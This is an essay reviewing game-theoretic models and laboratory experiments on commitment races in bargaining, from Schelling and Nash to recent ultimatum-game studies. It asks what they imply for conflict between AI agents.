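# Do commitment races end in disaster? Evidence from human bargaining and what it implies for AI agents

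## What a commitment race is and how to measure its outcome

In a commitment race, each party to a bargain gains by committing itself before the other does, so both hurry. The simplest model is chicken, a standard example in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Two drivers head toward each other on a road with room for one, and each can swerve or go straight. A driver does best by going straight while the other swerves. Swerving together is nearly as good, swerving alone is humiliating, and if neither swerves they crash. The table assigns payoffs to these results, listing the first driver's payoff first.

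| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Each driver's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. Against someone who will swerve, a driver gets 7 points by going straight and 6 by swerving. Against someone who will go straight, a driver gets 2 by swerving and 0 by going straight. A driver can settle the other's expectation by visibly giving up the ability to swerve. Suppose the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window, in full view of the second. The second driver can now get 2 by swerving or 0 by crashing, and swerves. Giving up the option to swerve has gained the first driver 7 points, one more than if both had swerved.

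But the second driver can reason the same way. If both drivers throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, each gets 0, the worst result in the table. By the time they see each other's wheel on the road, neither can steer away.

Throwing out the wheel is more tempting when such a crossing seems less likely. Let *q* be the chance that the other driver is throwing out the wheel right now, and assume that two drivers who keep their wheels will both swerve. Throwing out the wheel then yields 7(1 − *q*) on average, and keeping it yields 6(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, so throwing it out is better whenever *q* is below one third. A driver who puts the risk at 30 percent therefore expects to do better by throwing it out (4.9 against 4.8). If both drivers believe this, both have underestimated the risk, and they crash. Waiting leaves a driver worse off because it gives the other longer to act, so both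 have a reason to hurry.

### Demands, threats and commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling made the general point in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that "weakness is often strength" in bargaining. If one side has visibly lost the ability to concede, the other must concede or get nothing. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and that he then saw examples of it continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

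Schelling's main illustration is a house sale. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. Announcing this does no good if the seller knows the buyer's valuation. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. Buying at $19,000 would have left the buyer $1,000 better off than walking away, but with the bet in place it would leave the buyer $4,000 worse off, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

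A *commitment* is a step that removes one's own later option to accept less, or attaches a penalty to it. The *revocation cost* is the penalty for backing down, here $5,000. An *irrevocable commitment* is one that nobody can undo at any price. The bet is not irrevocable because, as Schelling points out, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. Betting with many people would be safer for the buyer, because the seller would have to track them all down.

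An irrevocable commitment differs from a tough demand or a threat because the party making it cannot later change its mind. A buyer who says "sixteen and not a cent more" has made a tough demand, and can pay seventeen the next day with only some embarrassment. A threat goes further by promising harm if the other side refuses, but the person making it may still be free to reconsider. Schelling observes in *The Art of Commitment* that nations bluff, and that they also make threats in earnest and then change their minds when the moment comes. Two parties whose tough demands conflict can still reach a deal after months of argument, but conflicting irrevocable commitments rule out a deal from the start.

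Most real commitments fall in between. Schelling describes union officials who persuade their members that anything much below $2 an hour would prove the negotiators incompetent. The officials can still sign for $1.60, but they may lose their positions for it. Nobody, including the officials, knows exactly how large this revocation cost is. A commitment works only if the other side can see it and believes it will hold. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, reduces this to two conditions, that the commitment be observable and irreversible. Real bargainers seldom meet both in full.

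### How both sides end up bound

Schelling shows how two commitments can conflict by imagining a society in which saying "cross my heart" makes a promise absolutely binding. When people there bargain face to face, the first offer settles the price within seconds. When they bargain by letter, each promise binds as soon as it is signed. A buyer signs a promise to trade at $16,000 while the seller's signed promise to trade at $19,000 is already in the post. There is no sale, because both are bound to different prices.

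Suppose the seller would have sold the house for anything above $15,000 (a figure added for this example). The *surplus*, meaning what the two gain together by agreeing, is then $5,000. In their letters, the buyer and seller each claim $4,000 of it. These are *incompatible demands* because they add up to more than the surplus. The result is an *impasse*, in which bargaining ends without agreement and both sides get their no-deal payoffs. It is also a *mutual loss*, an outcome worse for both than an available agreement, since a price of $17,500 would have given each of them $2,500.

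In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, described the same situation with two AIs in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Each AI can lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a contested resource. Because each needs some time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in that demand during the delay.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argued that such cases have a more general cause than slow post. He considered agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and so ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating. It will also give in to a credible threat, because once the threat is in place giving in has better consequences, unless concern for its reputation outweighs them. When two such agents meet, the one that committed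 first can largely dictate what the other does, so each wants to commit as early as possible.

Each also has a reason to wait, since an agent that has learned more about the world and its rivals will choose better commitments. Kokotajlo thinks the motive to commit early pulls agents into committing sooner than would otherwise be best for them. They would all gain if they all thought first and committed later, but each gains individually from going early, so each binds itself while it knows less than it will when it has to live with the commitment.

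"Early" here depends less on clock time than on whether an agent learns of the other's commitment before making its own, because only then can the other's commitment influence it. Schelling made the same point about letters, noting that a party known to be out of reach of the mail has an advantage because no message can deter it. An agent can win the race because it doesn't know of the other's commitment, but that ignorance can also cause the crash.

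The demands don't have to be greedy, either. In an example from *The Commitment Races problem*, two artificial general intelligences (AI systems with abilities as broad as a person's) each resolve to resist and heavily punish bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both are respectable definitions of a fair split, but they give different answers in many bargains. When the two systems meet years later, they are locked into all-out war over the difference.

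Kokotajlo labelled these claims as strong, vague and weakly held, and did not call disaster the default outcome. Kokotajlo also considers the objection that damaging fights are fairly rare among people, so there is little reason to expect worse from machines. Part of the reply is that a machine can bind itself by altering its own code. Researchers still disagree about whether very capable agents would fall into such races. But the objection's premise about people can be checked against decades of experiments, strikes and crises.

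### Expected loss

"Rare" and "costly" are separate quantities, and a fight needs several things to go wrong before it happens. The expected loss from a commitment race is a product of four terms:

**Expected loss = P(both commit) × P(demands incompatible, given both commit) × P(neither yields in time, given incompatibility) × share of the surplus destroyed**

Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so multiplying them does not assume that the steps are independent. "In time" means before any loss begins, so a strike that ends after three weeks counts as a failure to yield in time, with a small share of the surplus destroyed. If a bargain collapses permanently and nothing can be recovered, the share destroyed is 1.

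Here are two cases with invented numbers. In the first, a union and a firm bargain over wages, and both habitually take public positions that would be awkward to abandon. In the second, two nuclear powers confront each other over territory.

| | Wage talks | Nuclear confrontation |
|---|---|---|
| Both commit | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Demands incompatible | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Neither yields in time | 0.50 | 0.10 |
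| **Chance of a costly clash** | **0.36** | **0.01** |
| Share of surplus destroyed | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| **Expected loss (share of surplus)** | **0.011** | **0.010** |

The wage bargainers clash in more than a third of their negotiations and the nuclear powers in one of every hundred confrontations, but both pairs lose about 1 percent of the surplus on average. The frequency of clashes alone would make the wage bargaining look like a disaster and the nuclear relationship look like a success.

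The two results are equal only as fractions, though. One percent of what two countries gain by avoiding nuclear war is vastly more than one percent of the gains from a wage agreement. The wage bargainers can also try again next year, while the countries may not get another chance. If each confrontation has a 1 percent chance of ending in the crash, the chance that at least one of fifty does is about 40 percent. When nobody could recover from the loss, the chance of a clash should be considered separately, alongside the average.

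The product does not count unfairness. A party that surrenders nearly everything to a faster rival has done badly, but nothing has been wasted. The product also excludes the case in which only one side commits, and demands more than the other can possibly concede. Schelling lists this among the risks of the tactic. Such a blunder can do serious harm, but it is excluded because it can happen without a race.

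The four terms also affect one another. Schelling notes that the prospect of simultaneous commitment discourages people from committing, so fewer bargainers may risk a crash when it would be worse. Even after two commitments collide, the two sides may be able to escape. Both want to undo the deadlock, but each way of undoing it favors one of them, so they may fail. The third term measures how often they fail, and intuition is probably least reliable about this term.

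### What the historical record leaves out

When a commitment works perfectly, the rival sees it and doesn't press the matter, so historians have no dispute to record. Lists of strikes or crises therefore contain mostly cases in which something had already gone wrong.

James Fearon's *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (2002) shows how badly the choice of cases can distort a count of successes. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected 58 crises in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to defend the victim. They judged that the defender's threat had worked in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed the same cases, accepted only 10 as genuine, and found at most two successes. Both pairs agreed on what a success was, but Lebow and Stein had excluded the cases in which the threats were not very believable.

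Among recorded crises, believable threats work worse than doubtful ones, and Fearon explains this by looking at which states start crises. A state that expects serious resistance usually does not start one. The few that do want the prize badly and have already allowed for a fight, so they learn little from a believable counterthreat. When resistance seems unlikely, opportunists also start crises, and even a doubtful counterthreat can make them back down. In 1903, for example, Germany used gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela, believing that the United States was unlikely to object. When American warships massed in the Caribbean, Germany accepted arbitration, although it was far from clear that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) likewise argue that in present-day crises, a state that escalates has already taken the defender's visible characteristics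 into account.

For commitment races, the bias mostly exaggerates the danger. Parties who reach a recorded crisis are more stubborn than the average pair of bargainers, so the fraction of crises that end in war is too high an estimate for commitments in general. A list of crises also can't be used to estimate the first term of the formula, because it omits the cases where one side committed and the other quietly gave way. Laboratory experiments record every pair, including those who settle at once, but the players stand to lose only a few dollars.

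The other difficulty is that people also fail to agree for reasons unrelated to racing to commit. A union that overestimates a firm's profits may strike for a raise the firm cannot pay, though neither side has bound itself to anything. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, traces many inefficiencies to private information of this sort and discusses ways for agents to disclose and verify what they know. Sometimes people fail to agree because they cannot commit, when being able to would help both sides. In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly promise never to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

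Counting every strike and war as a failed commitment race therefore overstates the losses from these races, and may also lead to the wrong remedy. Classifying cases is hard even with good records because, as Schelling concedes, an observer can seldom tell whether a bargainer used a visible tactic by calculation, instinct or accident. The clearest cases are those in which each side made it harder for itself to back down before knowing that the other had done the same, while a deal that both preferred to fighting was still available.

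## What bargaining theory predicts when both sides can commit

Economists have built formal models of competing commitments since the 1950s. Their predictions range from immediate agreement to near-certain collapse. The models differ mainly in whether a commitment can fail and whether the party that made it can back out by accepting a penalty.

### The Nash demand game

In a game that John Nash published in 1953, two players divide a surplus of size 1. Each writes down a demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to 1 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each demand is a commitment because nobody can revise it afterward.

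An *equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Suppose one player demands 0.7 of the pie and the other demands 0.3. If the second player asks for more, the demands clash and the pie is lost. If the second player asks for less, they get a smaller share. The same reasoning applies to the first player, and to any two demands that add up to exactly 1, so every such pair is an equilibrium, including 0.99 and 0.01.

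Mutual overclaiming is an equilibrium too. If both players demand the whole pie, both get nothing, but neither can gain by changing only their own demand, because any positive demand still conflicts with the rival's. The game therefore has equilibria in which the players divide the whole pie and others in which they lose all of it.

Nash narrowed down the possible outcomes by adding a little uncertainty to the game, and arrived at an efficient split. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) points out that Schelling also had simultaneous moves and uncertainty in mind but came to expect impasse. Schelling was worried about a different uncertainty, which was whether the other side had already committed.

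Schelling argued in words and did not calculate how often the letters would cross. He thought that in the "cross my heart" society, bargaining theory would reduce to strategy and the mechanics of communication. In other societies, it was mainly an empirical question of who can commit and how. He also expected that two parties who feared a stalemate might agree to negotiate in secret, because pledging your reputation does little to bind you if nobody hears the pledge.

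### Backing down at a price

Vincent Crawford formalized Schelling's argument in 1982, and Dutta's *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (2012) presents a simpler version of the model. Two players simultaneously demand shares of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the pie, each player either sticks to their demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. Accepting carries a revocation cost. With probability *q* this cost exceeds the value of the whole pie, so the player sticks. Otherwise it is zero. Players learn their own cost, but not the other's, only after making their demands.

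Dutta shows that both players may demand (1 + *q*)/2 of the pie, where *q* is the chance that a player can't retreat for free. If *q* is 0.5, each demands three quarters and leaves the other a quarter. Players retreat if they can do so for free and otherwise stick to their demands. In a quarter of bargains both are stuck, and the pie is lost. A player could avoid this risk by accepting the quarter on offer, but a player who demands three quarters gets 0.375 of the pie on average, even counting the lost pies. In general the pie is lost with probability *q*², although both players are rational and know exactly how large the pie and the risk are.

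It might seem that they could just agree to split the pie evenly. But in a variant where both revocation costs become public once the demands are in, Dutta shows that no efficient equilibrium exists if *q* is below one half. Suppose both players plan to ask for half, and one of them asks for nearly everything instead. There are two cases in which this matters:

- The player who asked for more is stuck and the other is free to retreat. This has probability *q*(1 − *q*), and it gains the first player almost half the pie.
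- Both are stuck. This has probability *q*², and it costs the first player half the pie.

If the first player can retreat after all, they can still take the half on offer. The gain is more likely than the loss whenever *q* is below one half, so someone will always be tempted to try to commit. Some risk of waste is therefore unavoidable when commitments usually fail, but the waste is small. At *q* = 0.1, it can be as little as 1 percent of bargains. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* likewise finds that every equilibrium approaches a version of Nash's efficient split as both players' power to commit shrinks toward zero.

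Dutta's real-world example is a dispute in which the Indian government and the anti-corruption campaigner Anna Hazare made incompatible demands about the contents of a bill. Neither side could be sure which way public opinion would swing. Hazare attracted enormous support, so he stood to lose a great deal by retreating. The government had less sympathy to lose, and it backed down.

Abhinay Muthoo's 1996 model removes the uncertainty. Each side knows what backing down would cost both of them, and these costs rise with the size of the concession. The two sides reach an agreement without waste, and a player's share rises with their own cost of backing down. Neither side incurs this cost, but it affects the bargain because both can work out what would happen if they clashed.

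In Dutta's version of this model, a player who gives in takes a penalty of 1 unit for every unit conceded. Suppose the first player demands 0.9 of the pie, expecting the second to accept the remaining 0.1. The second player can demand 0.3 instead. The demands now exceed the pie by 0.2, so whoever gives in takes a penalty of 0.2. The first player has left the second so little that giving in would be worse than getting nothing (0.1 minus 0.2), so the second player will stick. The first player would still come away with 0.5 after giving in (0.7 minus 0.2), so they will concede.

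This argument rules out lopsided splits. If the two players face penalties of *k*₁ and *k*₂ per unit conceded, the first player's share must lie between *k*₁/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) and (1 + *k*₁)/(1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂).

| First player's cost per unit | Second player's cost per unit | First player's possible share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.73 to 0.76 |

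Raising the first player's penalty for backing down moves the range in that player's favor. Raising both players' penalties narrows the range, but they still agree. The same kind of penalty makes a quarter of bargains fail in Crawford's model, but none fail here because both players know how large the penalties are. That is a strong assumption, since Schelling's union officials didn't know their own penalties, let alone the firm's.

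### Irrevocable commitments that can fail

The most pessimistic forecast, from Ellingsen and Miettinen's *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008), is that both negotiators will try to claim the entire pie. In their model, each can pay a small cost *c* to attempt a commitment, which succeeds with probability *q* and then can't be undone. A negotiator whose attempt fails is flexible and accepts whatever a committed rival has left. If *q* is less than 1, both sides trying to claim everything is the only outcome that survives when each rules out bad strategies and expects the other to do the same.

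The reasoning is easiest to follow if two flexible players split the pie evenly. Neither should then pay to commit to half the pie or less, because staying flexible does at least as well against anything the rival might do and avoids the cost. Each player can therefore expect a rival who commits to demand more than half, and two such demands are incompatible. If both commitments hold, both players get nothing regardless of how much they demanded, but if only one holds, the player who made it earns more by having demanded more. A player who tries to commit at all should therefore claim everything.

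That leaves a choice between trying to claim everything and staying flexible. Assume that the two players' attempts succeed or fail independently. Suppose *q* is 0.9 and the rival tries to claim everything. A flexible player gets half the pie if the rival's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.05. A player who also tries gets the whole pie if only their own attempt succeeds (probability 0.09) and half if both fail (probability 0.01). That averages 0.095, nearly twice as much before subtracting *c*. For any *q*, trying is better than staying flexible by *q*(1 − *q*)/2 − *c* if the rival tries, and by *q*/2 − *c* if the rival stays flexible. So if *c* is below *q*(1 − *q*)/2, both players try, and both commitments hold with probability *q*².

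| | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both commitments hold: impasse | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| One holds: that player takes everything | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Neither holds: even split | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Average share per player, before paying *c* | 0.375 | 0.095 |
| Average share if neither could commit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An 81 percent chance of impasse deters neither player because conceding to a rival who has claimed everything earns nothing, so impasse is no worse. In the game of chicken, by contrast, a driver who swerved still got 2 points, so a high enough risk of a crash persuaded drivers to keep their steering wheels. A high enough risk of impasse would also deter players here if conceding earned them something. Suppose a rule capped demands at 0.8, so that a player who gave in would keep 0.2. Trying to commit to 0.8 against a rival who was doing the same would then be worthwhile only if *q*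 were below 0.6, even if the attempt were free.

The *q*² result also requires that the two commitment attempts succeed independently. If a common cause made both succeed or both fail, two attempts would lead to impasse with probability *q*. But a player would then gain nothing by trying to commit against a rival who was also trying, because neither could end up as the only one committed.

If attempts to commit never fail, a player who tries to commit against a rival doing the same wastes *c*, so each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Ellingsen and Miettinen find three possible outcomes. In two of them, one player commits and takes the entire pie while the other gives way. In the third, both randomize whether to commit, and conflict is very likely. If two flexible players would split the pie evenly, each player in this third outcome commits with probability 1 − 2*c*. When *c*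 is 1 percent of the pie, both commit 96 percent of the time, and each player's expected share is 1 percent of the pie.

An earlier paper on commitments that are certain to hold, *Disagreement and Authority* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2007), concluded that the only workable alternative to damaging conflict was a very unequal relationship in which one side has authority over the other. But if there is a small chance that the dominant side's commitment will fail, and the burden of trying to commit is low enough, the subordinate has a reason to try as well, and the two peaceful outcomes disappear.

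### Demands that strengthen the other side

Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the chance that a commitment succeeds at *q*, whether a negotiator asks for 60 percent of the pie or all of it. This is probably their most questionable assumption. In the example with a revocation cost of 1 per unit, an excessive demand made it easier for the other side to hold firm. If that is generally true, excessive demands have a downside that the *q*² calculation leaves out.

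In the thesis, Dutta works this out for revocation costs that can take any value from zero to more than the whole pie. The players learn the costs, with slight errors, after making their demands. If both face the same cost, disagreement disappears. Only the player who asked for more ever backs down, so each wants to ask for slightly less than the other, and no pair of incompatible demands is stable. Disagreement also disappears if the two costs are independent and tend to be high, and an even split is then one of the equilibria. The simpler model's bleak results therefore depend on its all-or-nothing costs.

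*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) analyzes a later model in which players can try again if they fail to agree. In each round, both players announce demands, and either can concede at a cost that rises with the amount conceded. If neither concedes, they start a new round, no longer bound by their old demands. Dutta illustrates this with the talks between Canada and the United States over Arctic waters from 1985 to 1988. At first, Canada's public claim to sovereignty left its negotiators little room. In a later round they avoided the sovereignty question, in effect retreating from the claim without saying so.

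In this model, bargainers agree at once if they know each other well enough to avoid outcomes that both dislike. Others may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds, but the delay has an upper limit if concession costs are substantial. Greater patience and higher concession costs both improve a player's prospects. When concession costs are very high, bargainers who know each other well have only one possible split. If they are also equally patient and value the pie in the same way, they divide it in proportion to their concession costs.

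For less familiar pairs, a larger penalty for conceding also makes longer delays possible. If conceding is impossible, the game becomes an endless series of Nash demand games, in which two players who always demand everything can disagree forever. Having even a limited way to concede therefore matters a great deal.

*Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) also lets commitments lapse after each round, but has the players take turns making offers. The players agree immediately. The player about to make an offer has no reason to pay for a commitment, since they can see what the other has committed to before deciding whether to meet it. Only the other player commits, so there are no conflicting commitments, and that player gets the better deal. If commitments carried over into later rounds, the waste would return.

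### Predictions that the cases can test

The models disagree most about the second term in the formula for expected loss, the chance that two committed parties have made incompatible demands. It is zero in Muthoo's model and one in Ellingsen and Miettinen's. An experimenter can measure it by letting people bind themselves and recording what they demand. If most of them commit to about half the pie, the prediction that they will claim everything is wrong. Ellingsen's *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* gives a reason to expect half. When the size of the pie is certain, evolution favors bargainers who accept any share of at least one half and refuse anything smaller, and two such bargainers never make incompatible demands.

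The impasse rate is a weaker test because different behavior can produce the same rate. Impasse in 25 percent of bargains is consistent with players who always try to commit to claiming everything and succeed half the time, or with players who try half the time and always succeed. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter has to count all attempts, including failed ones.

Nobody can observe *q* in a strike or an international crisis, but the models still predict different patterns. If revocation costs are visible, as Muthoo assumes, a leader who stakes their office on a demand should get a better deal without causing more breakdowns. If the costs are uncertain, as in Crawford's model, breakdowns should happen mostly in disputes where neither side could tell in advance how hard it would be to back down. Delay alone does not favor any of these models, because it can also arise when one side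 has private information about what it can afford, or when either side might be an obstinate type, who never accepts less than a fixed demand.

When there are more than two parties, the outcome should also depend on how many of them must approve a deal. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, each player can declare a minimum share, and the declaration binds with some fixed probability. If everyone must consent, there is always a wasteful equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if commitments are reliable enough and there are few enough players. If a majority can approve a deal, every equilibrium is efficient.

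## Laboratory bargaining with binding commitments

Chlaß and Miettinen ran the most direct test of these predictions. They let strangers commit irrevocably to a demand before dividing 12 euros. After some practice, when both partners could commit at the same time, nearly all of them committed to about half the money, and impasse almost disappeared. In the first rounds, however, impasse was probably about as common as without commitments.

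### The ultimatum game with and without commitments

The experiment builds on the *ultimatum game*, in which a proposer makes one offer to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects it. In the standard game, both players get nothing if the responder rejects the offer. *On the influence of hard leverage in a soft leverage bargaining game* (Bolton and Karagözoğlu, 2016) cites a 1991 study by Roth and colleagues in which proposers asked to keep an average of 61 percent of $10, and responders rejected 27 percent of the offers. If responders cared only about money, they would accept any positive amount, and proposers could keep nearly everything.

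In Chlaß and Miettinen's version, the proposer gets 2 euros if there is no deal and the responder gets nothing, so the surplus is 10 euros. The 288 participants were students in Jena, Germany. Each kept the same role for 16 rounds and met a new partner every time. They played one of three versions, with 96 people in each:

- With no commitment, the responder wrote down the smallest offer they would accept, and the proposer made an offer without seeing this figure.
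- With one-sided commitment, the proposer saw the responder's minimum before making an offer. The responder could raise the minimum afterward but not lower it.
- With simultaneous commitment, both players chose binding minimums without seeing the other's. If the two added up to more than 12 euros, the round ended in impasse. Otherwise the proposer made an offer, which had to respect both minimums, and the responder accepted or rejected it.

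If players care only about money, a responder who can commit should demand 10 euros, leaving the proposer with the 2 euros they would get anyway. A proposer should not commit at all, because committing can hurt them and never helps. Suppose a proposer commits to 6 euros. If the responder has committed to 5, the proposer can offer 5 and keep 7, with or without the commitment. If the responder has committed to 7, the demands clash, and the proposer gets 2 euros instead of the 5 they could have had without committing.

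Neither prediction held. No responder committed to 10 euros, and the most common choice in both versions of the game with commitments was 6 euros. Proposers committed too, although they had nothing to gain from it. By the last rounds of simultaneous commitment, almost all players in both roles were committing to 5 or 6 euros. The equal split had become a *focal point*, a division that each side expects the other to expect. Proposers who played without commitments demanded much more, and their demands grew with practice. By the end, about 80 percent of them were asking for more than half.

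The first term in the formula for expected loss was higher than the theory implies, because even players with no reason to commit did so. But the second term, the chance that the demands were incompatible, fell to almost zero. The other two terms equalled 1 by design, because nobody could back down from a clash and an impasse destroyed the whole surplus.

By the last round, agreement was about 21 percentage points more likely with one-sided commitment than with none, and about 26 points more likely with simultaneous commitment. In the journal version, published in January 2026, Chlaß and Miettinen report that efficiency was almost 100 percent in late rounds when players could commit. Responders earned 1.24 euros more per round with commitments than without, but did not earn more than the proposers.

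### The first rounds

A real commitment race may happen only once, so what people do before they have practiced matters more than what they do after 16 rounds. Chlaß and Miettinen write that commitment made agreement more likely from the outset, but their regression coefficients don't support this for simultaneous commitment. Its 26-point advantage over no commitment in round 16 shrinks by about 2.1 points for each earlier round, or about 32 points over 15 rounds. That would put simultaneous commitment about 6 points behind no commitment in the first round and level with it around the fourth. The advantage of one-sided commitment also starts close to zero.

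The players' earnings point the same way. Every agreement paid a pair 12 euros and every impasse paid 2, so average earnings imply how often pairs failed to agree. The trend lines that Chlaß and Miettinen fitted to earnings imply roughly these impasse rates:

| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | about a quarter | about a quarter |
| One-sided commitment | just over a fifth | a few percent |
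| Simultaneous commitment | about a third | near zero |

A straight trend line can miss what happened in any particular round, and with only 48 pairs in each version, the first-round difference between a quarter and a third amounts to three or four pairs. The data don't establish that simultaneous commitment did harm at first, but there is no sign that it helped. For a single race between inexperienced people, the best estimate from this experiment is that about a third of the surplus is lost, and most of that loss would have occurred without commitments too.

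After each round, players saw what each side had committed to and earned. Responders in the simultaneous version gradually stopped demanding more than half. Nobody met the same partner twice, so players were learning what strangers would demand, not coming to trust a particular partner.

### Why people committed to half

The first of several explanations Chlaß and Miettinen consider is a dislike of unequal outcomes. It explains why responders reject small offers, but not why responders with one-sided commitment asked for about half while proposers in the ordinary game asked for much more, even though both had almost the same power to exploit their partner.

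Another possibility is that people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often, which economists model as a *quantal response equilibrium*. A responder might then avoid an extreme commitment because a proposer who would lose little by refusing it might do so by mistake. This explanation fits when only one side can commit. But when both can, the model implies that proposers will commit to less than responders, because waiting pays them better. Yet by the final round, the two groups' commitments were indistinguishable.

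Reciprocity fits better. In the model that Chlaß and Miettinen use, a player who has lost the chance of an equal split becomes spiteful and will give up money to hurt the other. Suppose each euro the other player gets then feels like losing two thirds of a euro. If the responder has committed to 7 euros, the proposer can keep 5, but this feels like only 0.33 (5 minus two thirds of 7). The proposer therefore prefers an impasse, which pays the proposer 2 and the responder nothing. A commitment to 6 still allows an equal split, so it provokes no spite and the proposer accepts.

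With the same amount of spite, proposers can claim more in the ordinary game without being refused. A responder who is offered 4 euros values the deal at −1.33 (4 minus two thirds of 8). The responder also values impasse at −1.33, because the proposer still collects 2 euros, and so has no reason to refuse.

Chlaß and Miettinen chose the two-thirds figure because it matches the data. If every proposer were that spiteful, no commitment above 6 euros could succeed. But about a fifth of responders with one-sided commitment kept demanding more than half, and some proposers learned to give in. For simultaneous commitment, the model shows that both players committing to half is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

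Chlaß and Miettinen also suggest that people care about how much choice each side has. In the ordinary game, the proposer can pick from a dozen divisions while the responder can only say yes or no, so the responder may want compensation. A commitment by the responder narrows the proposer's choices, which gives the responder less reason to want compensation. Chlaß and Miettinen tested this with a questionnaire on moral reasoning, with mixed results. Without commitments, proposers who reasoned most in terms of equal rights initially asked for more for themselves, and this reversed only in the final round. Responders' moral reasoning was not clearly connected to their commitments.

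The most pessimistic forecast assumes that an uncommitted bargainer accepts whatever a committed rival has left. If reciprocity is even part of the explanation, it undermines that assumption. People sometimes refuse at their own expense, which makes claiming everything a poor strategy.

### Choosing whether to commit, and how firmly

People are slow to see the value of binding themselves. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007), participants at the University of Copenhagen divided 100 points. One player made a demand, then the other did, and both got nothing if the demands totaled more than 100. In one version, the second player could commit in advance not to look at the first player's demand, and the first player knew whether the second had committed. A player who will not look cannot be pressed into accepting what the first demand leaves, like Schelling's bargainer who cannot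 be reached by mail.

At first, fewer than 40 percent of second players committed by choosing not to look, but practice raised that share to more than 85 percent by the end. When the second player did not look, nearly 90 percent of players in each role demanded exactly half, and 93 percent of pairs agreed, compared with 76 percent when the second player looked.

In another version, the first player could not tell whether the second had chosen to look. Second players who chose not to look asked for 49 points on average, while first players asked for about 60. These pairs collected only 45 percent of the money, compared with 80 percent for pairs in which the second player looked. Committing not to look usually led to an even split when the first player could see the commitment, but hiding it wasted more than half the money, much as in Schelling's case of the crossing letters.

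Bolton and Karagözoğlu studied a commitment that one side could make at any moment during talks. Pairs of students at Pennsylvania State University played department heads dividing a salary budget, usually worth about $32. A quiz determined the better performer in each pair, and both students learned that the better performer had received 75 percent in the past. Each side therefore had a reasonable argument, one based on precedent and the other on equality. Some pairs bargained freely for ten minutes. In others, the better performer could also end the talks with an irrevocable final offer. The remaining pairs played an ultimatum game with the better performer as proposer.

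| | Pairs | Better performer's average share | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free bargaining | 29 | 55% | 3.4% |
| Free bargaining with optional final offer | 29 | 60% | 0% |
| Ultimatum game | 28 | 64% | 7% |

Only 3 of the 29 better performers who could make a final offer did so. They asked for 63, 70 and 74 percent, and their partners accepted. The other 26 averaged 58 percent, three points more than better performers without the option. Their partners seem to have allowed for the possibility of a final offer, since they conceded about nine points more in their first counteroffers. So a bargainer may gain from having the option to commit, even without using it.

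The low rate of disagreement is encouraging, but only one side could commit, so there was no race. The sample is also small. If the true rate of disagreement were 10 percent, all 29 pairs would still reach agreement about 5 percent of the time.

Free bargaining also worked because early positions were not binding. Among pairs that agreed without the final-offer option, the better performer first claimed an average of 68 percent of the budget, while the other side first offered them an average of 45 percent. If neither side could have moved from its first offer, both would have earned nothing. They would probably have opened more cautiously if those offers had been binding, as proposers in the ultimatum game did, but those proposers still asked for an average of 65 percent.

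When people can choose the strength of a commitment, many choose a weak one. In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders in an ultimatum game announced a minimum and set their own penalty for accepting less. Suppose a responder announces a minimum of $6 and a penalty of $2. Accepting $5 would still leave them $3 better off than refusing, so the proposer can ignore the announcement. With a penalty of $6, accepting any offer below $6 would leave them worse off than refusing.

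Fewer than 40 percent of responders chose a penalty large enough to make their commitment fully credible, although proposers tended to offer more to those who did. Chen and colleagues told some responders the smallest share the proposer would accept, and concluded that the others were unlikely to have chosen smaller penalties to leave room for a deal with a stubborn proposer. Chlaß and Miettinen, summarizing the same experiment, add that responders committed similarly whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment. That is less reassuring, because it suggests that these players were not considering the risk of a clash. In Jena, by contrast, responders committed to slightly less when proposers could commit too.

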